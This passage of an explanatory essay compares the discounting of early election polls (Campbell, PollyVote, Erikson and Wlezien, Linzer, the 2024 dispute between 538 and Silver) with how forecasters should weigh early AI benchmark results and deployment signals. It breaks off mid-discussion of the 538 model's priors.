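# Discounting early AI evaluations the way election forecasters discount early polls

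## What damping is, and what it would mean for AI forecasts

Damping is a correction that election forecasters make to early polls. They shrink a candidate's lead before they treat it as a forecast of the vote. Suppose that in June, five months before an election with two candidates, 58% of the people in a poll back one of them. A forecaster can read that number in two ways:

- Literal reading: the candidate will win 58% of the vote in November.
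- Damped reading, with half the lead removed: the candidate will win 54%.

The lead here is eight points, measured from an even split, and the damping factor is the share of that lead the forecaster removes. A factor of 0 leaves the poll unchanged, while a factor of 1 ignores the poll and forecasts a tie. In *Polls and Votes* (1996), the political scientist James Campbell concluded that forecasters should discount early presidential polls heavily. The forecasting project PollyVote took its formula from Campbell and uses a larger factor the further away election day is. Its explanation of the method appears in Midas Oracle's *Damped polls outperform prediction markets*.

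Forecasts of AI progress also rest on early readings. A new system gets a surprising score on a test, or a company finds that its programmers finish sooner with an AI assistant, and forecasters reason from there to what AI will do next year or in 2030. If such results predict the future as poorly as June polls do, forecasters ought to shrink them as well. But too much damping produces underestimates, and too little produces overreaction. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), whose *International AI Safety Report* surveys the evidence for governments, warn policymakers against both underestimating abilities that emerge quickly and overreacting to technical advances that may never become practical.

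### What a forecaster shrinks toward

Damping pulls a poll reading toward the forecaster's prior, which is what the forecaster would expect without that reading. This can raise a forecast as well as lower it. A candidate at 42% in June, for example, has a damped forecast of 46%. In a two-candidate race, an even split is a crude but usable prior. The Princeton Election Consortium's *Why is the PEC polls-only forecast so stable?* describes a better one built from polls alone, a weighted average of snapshots from the campaign so far, on the grounds that today's snapshot is not the best estimate of the final result.

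AI has no equivalent of the even split, so advice to discount an early result is incomplete unless it specifies the prior. Suppose the best system scored 40% on a test last year. Scores have been rising by ten points a year, so forecasters expect 50% this year, but a new system gets 60%. They suspect this score overstates the system's ability and want to estimate how it would do on fresh questions of the same kind. Two forecasters both use a damping factor of one half. One shrinks the score halfway toward the trend and estimates 55%. The other shrinks it halfway toward last year's best and estimates 50%, which is what everyone expected before the new system appeared.

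### Benchmarks and deployment signals

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks that researchers use to score AI systems, such as a few hundred mathematics problems with known answers. Because every system faces the same tasks, researchers can compare systems and track progress over time. Moritz Hardt, who has written a book on benchmarks, considers them fundamentally broken but fixable, according to Quanta Magazine's *He Wants AI Benchmarking To Be a Science, Not a Dark Art* (2026).

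One difficulty is that a benchmark can distinguish between systems only over part of its range. Bengio and colleagues report that when FrontierMath, a collection of very hard unpublished mathematics problems, came out in 2024, the leading systems scored under 2%. Scores that close to zero gave researchers little basis for ranking the systems. Scores near 100% have the same problem. Forecasters call these two ends of the range the floor and the ceiling.

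Some groups try to overcome the limits of a single test. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI trends, combines many benchmarks into one scale, the *Epoch Capabilities Index*. METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, rates each task by how long a human expert needs to do it. Its best-known measure, the time horizon, is the task length at which an AI agent (a system that carries out multi-step tasks by itself) succeeds half the time.

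A deployment signal is evidence from real use, such as the result of a productivity trial, the share of paid projects that an AI system completes acceptably, the accident rate of driverless cars, or a company's revenue from AI. Some of this evidence comes from uplift studies, which compare people who have an AI system with people who do not. Deployment signals are closer than benchmark scores to what most forecasters care about, but they arrive later. Bengio and colleagues note that in healthcare, a system that matches human diagnosis in research settings often needs another three to five years for regulatory approval, clinical integration and physician training. The first deployment signals can also be unrepresentative, because the people and firms that adopt a technology early are seldom typical of later users.

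Forecasters use both kinds of evidence. According to Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress*, about half the 2025 questions in AI Digest's yearly survey concerned benchmarks related to AI research, and the rest concerned real-world effects such as AI-enabled cyberattacks, revenue and public opinion. For their chapter on the years to 2030, Bengio and colleagues drew on expert forecasts from the Forecasting Research Institute and four scenarios from the OECD, the intergovernmental economic organisation. The scenarios range from a stall in progress to systems that match or surpass people at cognitive work. According to their report, the range is so wide partly because nobody yet understands well how benchmark performance relates to performance in real use.

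### Three reasons to distrust an early reading

Costa (2026), in *Frontier AI Forecasting Has a Measurement Problem*, sets out what goes into a benchmark score. Slightly simplified, the equation is

Y = h(θ; p, r, j) + ε

where Y is the score and θ is the system's underlying ability at the time of the test. The function h turns ability into a score, and it depends on how the testers prompt and equip the system (p), how much computing they allow it (r) and how they grade the answers (j). The last term, ε, is random error. Each reason for distrusting an early score belongs to a different part of this equation. An opinion poll has the same anatomy, with voters' preferences in place of ability.

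Measurement noise, ε, is the random error that would make a second reading differ from the first even though nothing had changed. In an evenly divided electorate, a poll of 1,000 randomly chosen voters will land within about three points of the truth 19 times in 20. An AI system that can solve half of all problems of a certain type will also score between 40% and 60% on a test of 100 of them 19 times in 20.

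If the noise in a reading is as large as the range of true values the forecaster thought plausible beforehand, the best estimate lies halfway between the reading and the prior (assuming bell-shaped errors). As more questions or polls come in, the noise falls, and the forecaster should damp less. AI scores are harder to damp because the same error in points can mean a small or a large error in ability. *A benchmark is a sensor* compares a score to an instrument reading whose error bar depends on where the system falls in the test's range.

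The thing measured will also change, so an accurate reading can be out of date by the time it matters. Campbell found that the front-runner's lead in American presidential campaigns generally narrows between the poll and election day. In AI, a METR researcher made predictions on 14 January 2026 about that year's progress in software engineering and found them "much too conservative" by the following month, according to Planned Obsolescence's *Revisiting a prediction ten months early* (2026).

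Shrinking an early lead works in elections because early leads usually shrink. But the METR researcher's forecasts failed because AI ability rose faster than expected, and pulling a new reading back toward an older, lower level would have made that kind of error worse. Whether damping helps with later change therefore depends on which way the quantity tends to move after the reading, and extra testing on the day of the reading can't determine that.

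Finally, a reading may measure something other than the target. A poll records the answers of people who agree to take part, while the target is how voters choose. *Bias and Excess Variance in Election Polling* (2022) estimates that polls overstated the Democrats' support by about two percentage points in the 2016 and 2020 presidential elections. For AI, *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) used data on real work inside two companies to check benchmark-based estimates of the length of task that AI can complete with an 80% success rate. It found the estimates 33 times too long for OpenAI and 41 times too long for Google.

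The benchmark side of Naam's comparison is converted from Epoch AI's combined index into METR-style task lengths, so part of the gap may come from the conversion. Even so, an error of that size isn't comparable to a poll lead that is twice what it should be. Benchmarks can also mislead when a system has seen the test questions during training and remembers the answers, because the score then reflects memory rather than skill.

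Damping is a poor remedy for this kind of mismatch. If a poll shows two candidates level at 50% in a year when polls overstate one party's support by two points, there is no lead to shrink, so the damped forecast keeps the whole error. The forecaster needs to estimate the size and direction of the gap and correct for it. Election forecasters can estimate it from past elections, because each vote count shows how far the final polls missed. AI forecasters have fewer chances to compare a benchmark with the real work it stands for.

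### Questions with a date and questions without one

A fixed-date question asks what a quantity will be on a stated day. An election is the standard example, since the date of the vote is known and forecasters predict the result. Some questions about AI also take this form, such as what the best score on a given benchmark will be on 31 December, or how much revenue the leading companies will report for the year.

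A threshold-date question, such as "When will AI automate coding?", asks when a quantity will first reach a stated level. According to Costa, forecasters usually choose an indicator, estimate how fast it is rising and calculate when it will cross the threshold.

PollyVote's kind of damping does not carry over directly to such a question, because its factor depends on the number of days until the election, and here the date is unknown. An error in the reading also causes an error in the forecast date, and an error of a given number of points shifts that date more when progress is slow. The threshold may be vague, too. "Automating coding" could mean that AI writes most of a company's code or that the company no longer needs programmers, and the two might be years apart.

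Forecasters can make the AI question somewhat more like an election forecast by asking how likely it is that AI will have crossed the threshold by the end of 2027, by the end of 2028, and so on. Each question then has a fixed date for checking the answer. But the series can stay open for a long time, and a forecaster who gives a late date may wait years to learn whether it was right, whereas everyone who forecasts an election finds out at once.

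### Would discounting have helped?

Nobody appears to have published a comparison between early AI evaluations and early polls. The closest work is Costa's audit of 62 AI systems, which examines whether the public record can support dated forecasts at all. Only seven of the systems had both an estimate of the computing used to train them and a METR time horizon, which is very little data for predicting the second from the first. Costa concludes that a dated forecast is a claim about the whole measuring system as well as about a curve. The audit does not test whether shrinking a score improves a forecast. Damping AI results therefore has no literature of its own and has to be tested case by case.

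Discounting AI forecasts may have mixed results. In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (2026), the writer Benjamin Todd scored various groups' forecasts against 18 months of AI progress. Superforecasters, people with an outstanding record of predicting geopolitical events, underestimated progress the most, along with the general public. AI experts did better but still underestimated it. A further discount would have made all of these forecasts worse. Company leaders, however, were slightly too optimistic. Todd suggests a discount that would have worked for them, which is to assume that whatever they promise within six months will take between six and 18 months.

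Todd's results fall well short of a general rule, because they cover only eighteen months of unusually fast progress and forecasters who share an outlook tend to be wrong together. They also describe forecasts as a whole, so they don't show that people trusted early results too little. For 2025 alone, the errors were less one-sided. According to the AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026*, the combined forecast in the AI Digest survey was about right on benchmarks, too low on revenue growth, and too high on how much the public would care about AI.

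The test for each case is whether discounting the early evidence would have made the forecast better or worse, and why. Suppose the candidate in the invented election gets 53% of the vote. The damped forecast of 54% misses by one point and the literal forecast by five, so damping helped. If the candidate gets 57%, the damped forecast misses by three points and the literal one by only one. A single result proves little, so the reason for the error matters as much as its size. Damping makes sense next time if the miss came from noise, but not if it came from steady growth.

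The test is fair only if the forecaster could have known the prior on the day of the reading, because with hindsight anyone can always find a prior and a damping factor that give the right answer. For an AI forecast, the fair prior is usually the trend before the new result or the record of earlier systems at the same stage. Where the outcome is still unknown, as with the automation of coding, we can check only whether later evidence has moved forecasters toward the early reading or away from it.

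## June polls in American presidential elections

Campbell based his advice to discount early polls on a comparison of old polls with election results. Since the 1930s the polling company Gallup has asked Americans whom they would vote for if the presidential election were held that day. Campbell took the answers at seven points in each election year, from mid-June to early November, for the 12 elections from 1948 to 1992. He split undecided respondents and supporters of minor candidates evenly between the two main parties, treated the votes the same way, and checked how accurate each poll would have been as a forecast if taken at face value.

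The candidate who led the polls in mid-June won seven of the 12 elections, little better than a coin toss. The polls' median error was 7.3 percentage points. Forecasting a tie every time would have given a median error of 4.4 points, so ignoring the polls (a damping factor of 1) was more accurate than taking them at face value (a damping factor of 0).

The polls improved over the summer. The leader in late July won nine of the 12 elections, and by early September the median error had fallen to 2.9 points, although the 1976 poll still missed by about eight. Leaders in late September and mid-October won every time except 1948, when Harry Truman came from behind. Leaders in the last November polls won one election fewer than the October leaders. Counting winners is a crude way to score a forecast, because a one-point error can put the wrong candidate ahead in a close race, while the right candidate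 can still lead in a landslide despite a ten-point error.

### Why a slope below 1 means cutting the lead

June polls are poor predictors of the vote, but forecasters can still use them. In an invented example, candidates who polled at 60% in June finished with 54% on average, those at 55% finished with 52%, and those at 45% finished with 48%. These results lie on a straight line with a slope of 0.4, so each extra point in the June poll went with only 0.4 points more of the vote. A forecaster who repeats the poll number will overestimate the leader and underestimate the trailing candidate. Keeping 40% of the lead removes that error, so the damping factor, which is the share of the lead to remove, is one minus the slope, or 0.6.

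Real elections scatter around the line, and forecasters use regression, a standard statistical method, to find the line that fits them best. For the candidate of the party that holds the White House, the line is

vote − 50 = α + β × (poll − 50)

Here β is the slope, and α allows the party in power to do better or worse than a tied poll would suggest. If α were 0 and β were 1, the poll number would be the best forecast. Campbell found slopes well below 1 at all seven points in the year, with the smallest for the early polls.

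The correction makes a large difference in June. In Campbell and Wink (1990), *Trial-Heat Forecasts of the Presidential Vote*, an earlier version of the work that covered 11 elections, June polls missed the vote by nearly eight points on average when read literally and by 3.4 points after regression. For late July, regression cut the average error from nearly six points to 3.3. These gains are somewhat overstated because Campbell and Wink fitted the lines to the same elections they then "forecast". Their 1960 forecast, for example, relied partly on results from 1964 to 1988, which were not available in June 1960.

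The 1992 election was a proper test of the method. By then Campbell was using an equation that combined the early September poll with one of the fundamentals, economic growth in the second quarter of the year. The equation sums a little over half of the poll percentage, about twice the growth rate, and a constant of almost 23 points. President George H. W. Bush polled at 42.5% in early September, and growth was weak. The equation predicted that he would win 47.1% of the two-party vote, and he received 46.5%. Read as a forecast, the poll was four points too low, while the equation was 0.6 points too high.

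Regression also gives the prior, the level m toward which a forecast shrinks a poll. The forecast is m + β × (poll − m), so it matches the poll only when the poll equals m. Campbell's line for early September predicts 51.9% for the candidate of the party in power when the poll shows a tie. *Forecasting Elections* (Rothschild 2009) gives a slope of 0.55 for early September polls, taken from Campbell's later work. Combining that slope with the 51.9% puts m at about 54%. The prior for the party in power was therefore better than an even split, and if its candidate polled at 52% in early September, the forecast would be higher than the poll.

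PollyVote's formula leaves out this bonus and shrinks every lead toward 50%:

forecast = (poll − 50) × (1 − damping factor) + 50

In the example that Midas Oracle reproduces, a candidate averages 46.1% in the polls, 3.9 points below an even split. A damping factor of 0.17 reduces that deficit by 17%, to about 3.2 points, so the forecast is 46.8%. Campbell estimated PollyVote's damping factors from the elections of 1948 to 2004.

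A poll can be far off when read literally and still be useful for forecasting. Jennings, Lewis-Beck and Wlezien show this in *Election Forecasting* with two sets of simulated contests. In one set, the polls were right on average but scattered widely around the vote. In the other, leads in the polls shrank by about half by the vote, with little scatter. Read literally, the first set of polls missed by 3.7 points on average and the second by 8.1. After regression, the typical error was 4.6 points for the first set and 1.7 for the second (on a measure that gives large misses extra weight). A forecaster who knows the size of a consistent error can correct for it, but can't correct for random scatter in the same way.

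### How polls become informative during the year

In *The Timeline of Presidential Elections*, the political scientists Erikson and Wlezien (2012) assembled nearly 2,000 national polls from the 15 elections between 1952 and 2008. They take a given day, such as the 200th before the vote, and compare the polls on that day in every election year with the results. Repeating this for each day shows how the link between polls and votes strengthens over the year, and so how much the discount should fall as the election approaches.

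One measure of that link is R², the share of the variation in election results that the polls account for. It is 0 if the polls are useless and 1 if they predict perfectly. According to Sides, a political scientist who published the pair's graph before the book came out, polls taken 300 days before the election, in early January, have little predictive value. R² rises sharply over roughly the next three months, as the primaries make the eventual nominees better known. It rises even more sharply in the last three months, during the general election campaign. Mid-June, about 140 days before the vote, falls between these two rises.

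By the end of the campaign, polls predict the vote closely. Jennings and colleagues cite Erikson and Wlezien's book for a correlation of 0.98 between the final polls and the vote, or an R² of about 0.96. *Markets vs. polls as election predictors* (Erikson and Wlezien, 2012) reports a correlation of 0.91, or an R² of about 0.83, for a longer period, 1936 to 2008, that includes the first decades of scientific polling.

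The early polls in the book look better than Campbell's if we count only how often they had the eventual winner ahead. They did so in 11 of 15 elections by mid-April, compared with seven of 12 for Campbell's June polls. But the two counts cover different years and pollsters, and there would have been no gap if two close elections had gone the other way.

The slopes appear in an earlier paper, Erikson and Wlezien's *Are Political Markets Really Superior to Polls as Election Predictors?* (2008). For the elections of 1952 to 2000, the slope starts below 0.4 at 200 days before the vote and ends at about 0.8. The damping factor is therefore more than 0.6 in April and about 0.2 on election eve. The party in power also tends to do better than its summer polls, but this advantage disappears late in the campaign.

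### Damped polls against a betting market

Erikson and Wlezien estimated those slopes to settle an argument about betting markets. Since 1988 the University of Iowa has run the Iowa Electronic Market, where people buy and sell shares in presidential candidates. In its vote-share market, a share in a candidate who wins 44% of the vote pays 44 cents, so the share's price forecasts the candidate's vote share. The market's organisers had shown that prices were closer to the result than same-day polls about three-quarters of the time. Many economists, lawyers and journalists concluded that markets forecast elections better than polls did.

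Erikson and Wlezien accepted the figures but thought the comparison unfair, because a market price is a forecast of election day, while a poll records what people prefer on the day they answer. So they used regression to turn each day's polls into a forecast before comparing them with the market. For each election they used only the results of earlier ones, so the forecasts for 1988 drew on the nine elections from 1952 to 1984. The table gives the average error of each method, in percentage points, over roughly the last 200 days of each campaign (159 days in 1988).

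| Election | Polls read literally | Iowa market price | Damped polls |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1988 | 5.55 | 3.93 | 2.86 |
| 1992 | 7.06 | 5.68 | 4.21 |
| 1996 | 5.32 | 1.01 | 1.76 |
| 2000 | 3.08 | 0.84 | 1.16 |
| 2004 | 1.52 | 0.89 | 0.79 |
| All five | 4.46 | 2.41 | 2.13 |

Discounting improved the poll forecast in each of these elections and cut the average error by more than half. The forecasts used only information available at the time, so they are stronger evidence for discounting than Campbell and Wink's original fit.

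The market also beat the undamped polls every time, because traders discounted the polls too. In 1988 they ignored the summer surge of the Democrat Michael Dukakis, when one poll put him 17 points ahead of Bush. In 1992 they expected a Republican recovery that didn't happen. Erikson and Wlezien suggest that some traders may have relied on a well-known economic model that predicted 56% for Bush. That model had an excellent record up to 1988 but was a bad prior in 1992.

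Damped polls beat the market by a much smaller margin than they beat the raw polls, and the market was more accurate in 1996 and 2000. Averaging the poll forecasts over a week reduced their error to 1.7 points and made them more accurate than the market in four of the five elections. Erikson and Wlezien also tried discounting the market prices, but the damped polls were still closer to the result on 64% of the dates. Five elections are a small sample, however. Erikson and Wlezien point out that hundreds of daily comparisons within one campaign are not independent, because a market that is wrong on Monday will usually be wrong on Tuesday.

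Iowa also ran a winner-take-all market, in which a share pays a dollar if the candidate wins the popular vote and nothing otherwise. Its price should reflect the chance of winning, which depends on the expected vote and on how far the forecast might miss. If errors follow the usual bell-shaped curve, then

chance of winning = Φ((forecast − 50) / s)

where s is the typical size of an error and Φ converts the result into a probability. Suppose the damped forecast is 54%. If the typical error is four points, the candidate has an 84% chance of winning, but if it is eight points, the chance is only 69%.

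In the four elections from 1992 to 2004, chances calculated this way from the polls were closer to the outcome than the market price on 87% of days. More than three months before the vote, prices stayed near 50 cents almost regardless of the polls. Traders expected more upsets than occurred. Discounting the polls narrowed the predicted margins but still gave the leader a much higher chance of winning than the market did. A forecaster can therefore discount a lead heavily and still be confident that the leader will win.

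### The reply from the markets' side

Defenders of markets answered that Erikson and Wlezien had corrected only one of the two competitors. Election markets have a known fault, the favourite-longshot bias, which makes shares in likely winners too cheap and shares in outsiders too expensive. Rothschild argues that this bias is as regular as the shrinking of poll leads, so a forecaster should correct it too. His correction, which he took from earlier research on markets, is

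corrected chance = Φ(1.64 × Φ⁻¹(price))

where Φ⁻¹ is the reverse of the conversion above. A price of 85 cents becomes a chance of about 96%. This is damping in reverse, since it moves the forecast further from an even chance.

Rothschild tested both corrected methods on 74 races from 2008, 50 of them state contests for president and 24 for the Senate, over the last 130 days of the campaign. He used prices from Intrade, a commercial betting site. In the presidential contests, the corrected prices were more accurate than the poll-based forecasts until mid-September, and they were most useful where the outcome was in doubt. In the Senate races, the differences were not statistically significant. Without the correction, the market prices were slightly less accurate than the damped polls of FiveThirtyEight, a forecasting website.

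The effective sample is smaller than 74, though the races far outnumber the five national elections. They all took place in one year, almost every uncertain race went to the Democrat or the party out of power, and errors that many races share do not cancel out.

Erikson and Wlezien returned to the question in 2012, comparing polls with betting odds just before 16 presidential elections between 1936 and 2008. The odds added nothing to a forecast that already used the final polls. That doesn't refute Rothschild, who found that markets had their main advantage months before the vote. The dispute over early forecasts remains open, but both sides discount the polls before using them, so neither supports reading a June poll literally.

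### A year when damping made things worse

The 2008 election was also the clearest failure of damping. *Combining Forecasts* (Graefe, Armstrong and colleagues, 2013), a paper from the team behind PollyVote, tested damped polls over the last 100 days of six campaigns. Compared with a typical single poll, damped forecasts reduced error by 52% to 71% in the four elections from 1992 to 2004 and by 39% in 2012, but increased it by 40% in 2008.

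The team attributes the failure to the financial crisis, which struck in mid-September and widened Barack Obama's lead over John McCain. The regression had learned from earlier elections that leads usually shrink, so it kept cutting a lead that was about to grow. No one could have known this in August from the polling record. A forecaster who damps the polls every four years should expect this to happen sometimes. (Some of the gain in the other years came from averaging a week of polls, which the team did before damping them.)

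PollyVote later added another form of caution, the naive forecast, which uses a very simple rule such as assuming that nothing will change. *The PollyVote Forecast for the 2024 US Presidential Election* (Graefe, 2024) describes a combined forecast that averages naive forecasts with polls, people's expectations and statistical models. According to PollyVote's *naive forecast* page, including a naive forecast is a way to acknowledge uncertainty. The effect is similar to damping, because the average moves toward the simple rule's prediction.

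### Other elections need other discounts

Jennings and colleagues looked beyond American presidential elections, gathering more than 26,000 polls from 338 elections in 44 countries between 1942 and 2014. They asked how early a forecaster can commit to a forecast without losing much accuracy. They measured the error of regression-based forecasts on the day before the vote, then looked for the earliest date from which forecasts were no longer clearly worse. They also repeated the search allowing slightly more error.

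| Extra error allowed | US presidential elections | Presidential elections in all countries | Legislative elections |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 48 days before | 30 days before | 19 days before |
| Half a point | 86 days before | 48 days before | 139 days before |
| One point | More than 200 days before | 86 days before | More than 200 days before |

The authors estimate from results like these that the best trade-off between lead time and accuracy comes two to three months before the vote. For an American election in early November, that means August or early September, close to the date Campbell chose for his model.

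The cut-off is less precise than the number of polls suggests. "Not clearly worse" means that the difference could be due to chance, which is harder to rule out with few elections. The American column covers only 16 elections, so part of its long lead time may come from the small sample. The bottom row does not prove that polls in April are nearly as good as polls in November.

The contrast between the last two columns matters more for damping. If a forecaster can accept an extra half point of error, polls are usable 139 days before a legislative election but only 48 days before a presidential one. The authors suspect that voters in legislative elections rely more on lasting attachments to parties. Jennings and Wlezien (2015), in *Political Parties and the Timeline of Elections*, report that polls for British parliamentary elections become informative years in advance, while American presidential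 polls have almost no relationship to the vote 300 days before the election. They also find that in legislative elections, support for small and old parties settles earlier than support for large and new ones.

A forecaster who applied an American discount to a British poll would discard useful information. Even a discount that is right on average can fail in a particular campaign. Jennings and colleagues point to the British election of 2017, when the opposition Labour Party rose by nearly 20 points in the polls during the campaign.

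### What made the discount learnable

Election forecasters could estimate the discount from past elections instead of guessing it. Each election gives the regression one pair of numbers, the poll result on a given day and the vote that followed. A dozen pairs is a small sample, but it was enough to give a stable estimate for September polls. Campbell and Wink recalculated the slope for early September polls leaving out each of their 11 elections in turn, and it stayed between 0.46 and 0.51. Their equation also included economic growth.

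Because election dates are known in advance, forecasters can match polls from different campaigns by the number of days left. They can group a poll taken 150 days before the 1988 election with polls taken 150 days before earlier elections, estimate the slope between those polls and the results, and use it in the next campaign. Without a fixed end date, they would not know whether to treat a new poll like one from June or one from October. Daily forecasting models have since refined the weighting, but it still depends on the number of days left until a known election day.

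It also helped that polls and results are both shares of the vote, so a slope of 0.5 means that half the lead survives. A predictor on a different scale is still usable if there are enough cases with known results to work out the conversion. Campbell's growth rate is not measured in votes, but in past elections one extra point of second-quarter growth corresponded to about two points of the vote.

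AI forecasters usually have far less history from which to work out such a conversion.

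## Why early leads shrink, and the 2024 dispute over Biden's chances

A regression on past elections shows how much of a June lead usually survives until November, but it doesn't explain why the rest disappears. Forecasters without such a history need to know why, because the reason determines whether they should discount their own early readings in the same way.

The best-known explanation comes from the statistician Andrew Gelman and the political scientist Gary King. In *Why Are American Presidential Election Campaign Polls so Variable* (1993), they asked why polls swung widely during campaigns when political scientists could predict the vote to within a few points from information available months ahead. If campaign events were changing people's minds, the result should have been hard to predict before those events happened.

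Gelman and King's *Party Competition and Media Messages in U.S. Presidential Elections*, a book-chapter version of the argument, compares polls with a model that the political scientist Steven Rosenstone built from economic and political conditions. In July 1984 the model missed the national vote by 0.3 percentage points, while the polls missed by an average of 5.3.

Gelman and King first tested some simpler explanations on more than 67,000 interviews from the 1988 campaign. Sampling error, at about four points, was too small to explain swings of 10 or 20. If voters had kept quiet when their candidate was doing badly, the share of undecided Republicans should have risen during the Democratic convention while the share of undecided Democrats fell, but the two moved together. The swings also weren't just undecided voters returning to their parties, because the undecided share did not fall during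 the campaign, and Bush gained support among Democrats too.

Their own explanation is that voters learn. Early in a campaign, most people know little about the candidates and have no reason to find out more until they have to vote. They answer pollsters sincerely, based on whatever they have heard. By election day they know enough to vote according to the fundamentals, such as the state of the economy, and their party loyalty and ideology. Gelman and King call these informed choices "enlightened preferences". For example, Dukakis looked more conservative than he was at the end of the 1988 primaries because he was running against only Jesse Jackson. His support changed as voters learned more about him.

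Party conventions provide some evidence for this. Between 1964 and 1992, support for the Republican candidate rose after every Republican convention and fell after all but one Democratic convention. Conventions contain few surprises, so voters who had already thought the choice through would have had little reason to change their minds.

Gelman and King acknowledge that they cannot prove their explanation, since they had no direct measure of what voters knew. They also limit it to contests with plenty of information and evenly matched campaigns, which rules out most primaries. Later evidence supports their explanation. In *Understanding persuasion and activation in presidential campaigns* (2011), Kaplan, Park and Gelman studied individual poll responses from more recent elections. Summarising the results in Washington Monthly's *A Non-Random Walk Down Campaign Street* (2012), Gelman writes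 that party loyalty and ideology predicted people's preferences better as the 2000, 2004 and 2008 campaigns went on.

### The discount when support returns to a stable level

If Gelman and King are right, events move a candidate's support away from a stable level m, which the fundamentals set, and it then drifts back. A simple model of this mean reversion shows why early leads should be discounted.

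Suppose a candidate's true support today is x points above m. If support reverts at a rate k per day, the gap we should expect after t days is

x × exp(−kt)

New events keep disturbing support, so the gap never closes for good. Across many campaigns on the same day, the gaps would have some variance V, which we assume stays the same throughout the year. A poll shows y, which is the true gap x plus measurement noise with variance v.

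The forecaster has two corrections to make. Polls vary by V + v in total, but only V of that is real, so the best estimate of today's gap is y × V/(V + v). The forecaster then multiplies by exp(−kt) to allow for the reversion still to come. The share of the poll's gap that survives both corrections is

slope = exp(−kt) × V/(V + v)

and the damping factor is one minus the slope.

In a hypothetical race where m is 50%, a candidate polls at 58% with 150 days to go. True support typically lies four points from m (V = 16), the poll's typical error is two points (v = 4), and half of any gap from m closes in 150 days (k ≈ 0.0046). Correcting for noise reduces the eight-point gap to 6.4 points, and reversion halves that to 3.2. The forecast is 53.2%, and the damping factor is 0.6.

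With these numbers, the slope would be 0.32 at 200 days and 0.8 on election eve, close to the slopes that Erikson and Wlezien estimated from real polls. The stable level, m, matters as much as the slope. If the economy favoured the other party and m were 46%, the same poll would give a forecast of only 50.8%.

### The discount when support wanders

In a random walk, support doesn't revert to any level and is equally likely to rise or fall from wherever it is. Many people have thought of campaigns this way. The forecaster Nate Silver, quoted in Washington Monthly, wrote in 2010 that a random walk was usually the most robust assumption for races with lots of polling.

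In a random walk, the best forecast of future support is today's support. The term exp(−kt) becomes 1, which leaves

slope = V/(V + v)

where V is now the forecaster's uncertainty about current support before seeing the poll. The number of days has dropped out of the formula. With the same values as before, the forecast is 56.4% whether the election is tomorrow or a year away.

Distance from the election still affects how sure the forecaster can be. The table shows the 58% poll under both models, assuming that support typically moves by 0.3 points a day in the random walk.

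| Days before the vote | Forecast with reversion | Chance of winning | Forecast with a random walk | Chance of winning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 56.4% | over 99% | 56.4% | over 99% |
| 150 | 53.2% | 81% | 56.4% | 94% |
| 300 | 51.6% | 66% | 56.4% | 88% |

**Distance from the event is a reason to shrink an early lead only if the lead tends to return to some level. Without that tendency, only noise justifies shrinking it, and distance calls for a wider range around the same forecast.**

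The pollsters' discount is hard to carry over to AI mainly because the ability of the best AI systems has no obvious level to fall back to. A forecast for 2030 therefore has no reason to mark down today's level just because 2030 is years away. This doesn't rule out assuming that progress will slow.

We can't tell from a low slope in past data what caused it. A slope of 0.4 could come from strong reversion and fairly accurate polls, as in the example, or from very noisy polls with no reversion. More polls would help in the second case but do little in the first. *Bias and Excess Variance in Election Polling* describes a related mistake. When preferences shift during a campaign, judging polls by the election result makes even extremely accurate ones look biased.

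### How Linzer's model shifts weight to the polls

Forecasters can let the data determine how much weight polls get, instead of choosing one fixed damping factor for each date. *Dynamic Bayesian Forecasting of Presidential Elections in the States* (Linzer, 2012) describes a model that does this. Its prior is a historical forecast of the vote in each state, based on economic growth, the president's approval rating and how long the incumbent party has held the White House. The forecaster decides how much to trust this prior, and the model then updates it with every new state poll.

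Linzer connects the polls to the election with a random walk that runs backwards. Support on election day is the starting point, the day before differs from it by a small random step, and so on back to the latest poll. An early poll is therefore many steps away from the result and contains little information about it. Simplified to one state and one poll, the weight on the poll is

weight = S/(S + v + dt)

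where S is the variance of the historical forecast's error, v is the poll's noise and d is the variance that each day adds. If S is 16, v is 4 and d is 0.09, the poll gets 48% of the weight at 150 days and 80% on election eve.

This is consistent with the previous result. Linzer's model contains a random walk, but it discounts early polls more because it also uses outside information about where the race will end. If the historical forecast is 50% and the polls show 58%, the model projects a decline by November, which amounts to mean reversion. An AI forecaster could justify the same discount with equally good independent evidence of where a quantity will end up.

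Linzer tested the model by replaying the 2008 campaign with 1,731 state polls. The early historical forecasts missed the state vote by an average of 3.4 points. Polls from four months before the election reduced that error by only 0.3 points, and most of the improvement came in the last six weeks. By election day the average error was 1.4 points, and the model had the wrong winner only in Indiana.

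PollyVote's damping, which failed that year, shrank Obama's lead toward an even split. Linzer instead pulled the polls toward priors based on national forecasts, which had Obama at 56.8% early in the campaign and 54.3% later. Obama polled below those levels for most of the campaign, so this usually raised his forecast, and he won 53.7%. But Linzer did this after the election, when the historical forecast was already known to have been good.

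Linzer also varied how much weight the model gave the prior. Above a certain weight, the model's ranges became misleadingly narrow, and the polls could hardly change the forecast until just before the election. Forecasters argued about that danger in 2024.

### July 2024: the same polls, different forecasts

In mid-July 2024, President Joe Biden was slightly behind Donald Trump in the polls. The forecasting site 538 gave Biden a 53% chance of winning, while Nate Silver's model gave him 28%. Silver had founded the site as FiveThirtyEight and took his model with him when he left, so 538 was using a new one by G. Elliott Morris. The table shows how each model produced its forecast of the national vote, using figures from Silver's *Why I don't buy 538's new election model*.

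| | 538 | Silver |
|---|---|---|
| Polls | Trump by 1.9 points | Trump by 2.0 |
| Fundamentals | Biden by 3.3 | Biden by 2.5 |
| Approximate weight on fundamentals | 85% | 30% |
| Forecast | Biden by 2.6 | Trump by 0.6 |
| Biden's chance of winning | 53% | 28% |

The inputs were similar, so most of the disagreement came from the weights. (Biden's chance at 538 was only 53% despite the forecast lead because a Democrat was likely to need more than half the national vote to win the Electoral College, and because the model allowed for large errors.)

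The 538 model descended from Linzer's. Its prior came from 11 economic indicators, presidential approval, incumbency and each state's past votes. When the model launched in June, 538 said it expected these fundamentals to miss the margin in an average state by about 6.5 points. Polling margins had historically moved by about nine points between that stage of the campaign and election day. Those figures alone would make the fundamentals the better guide in June.

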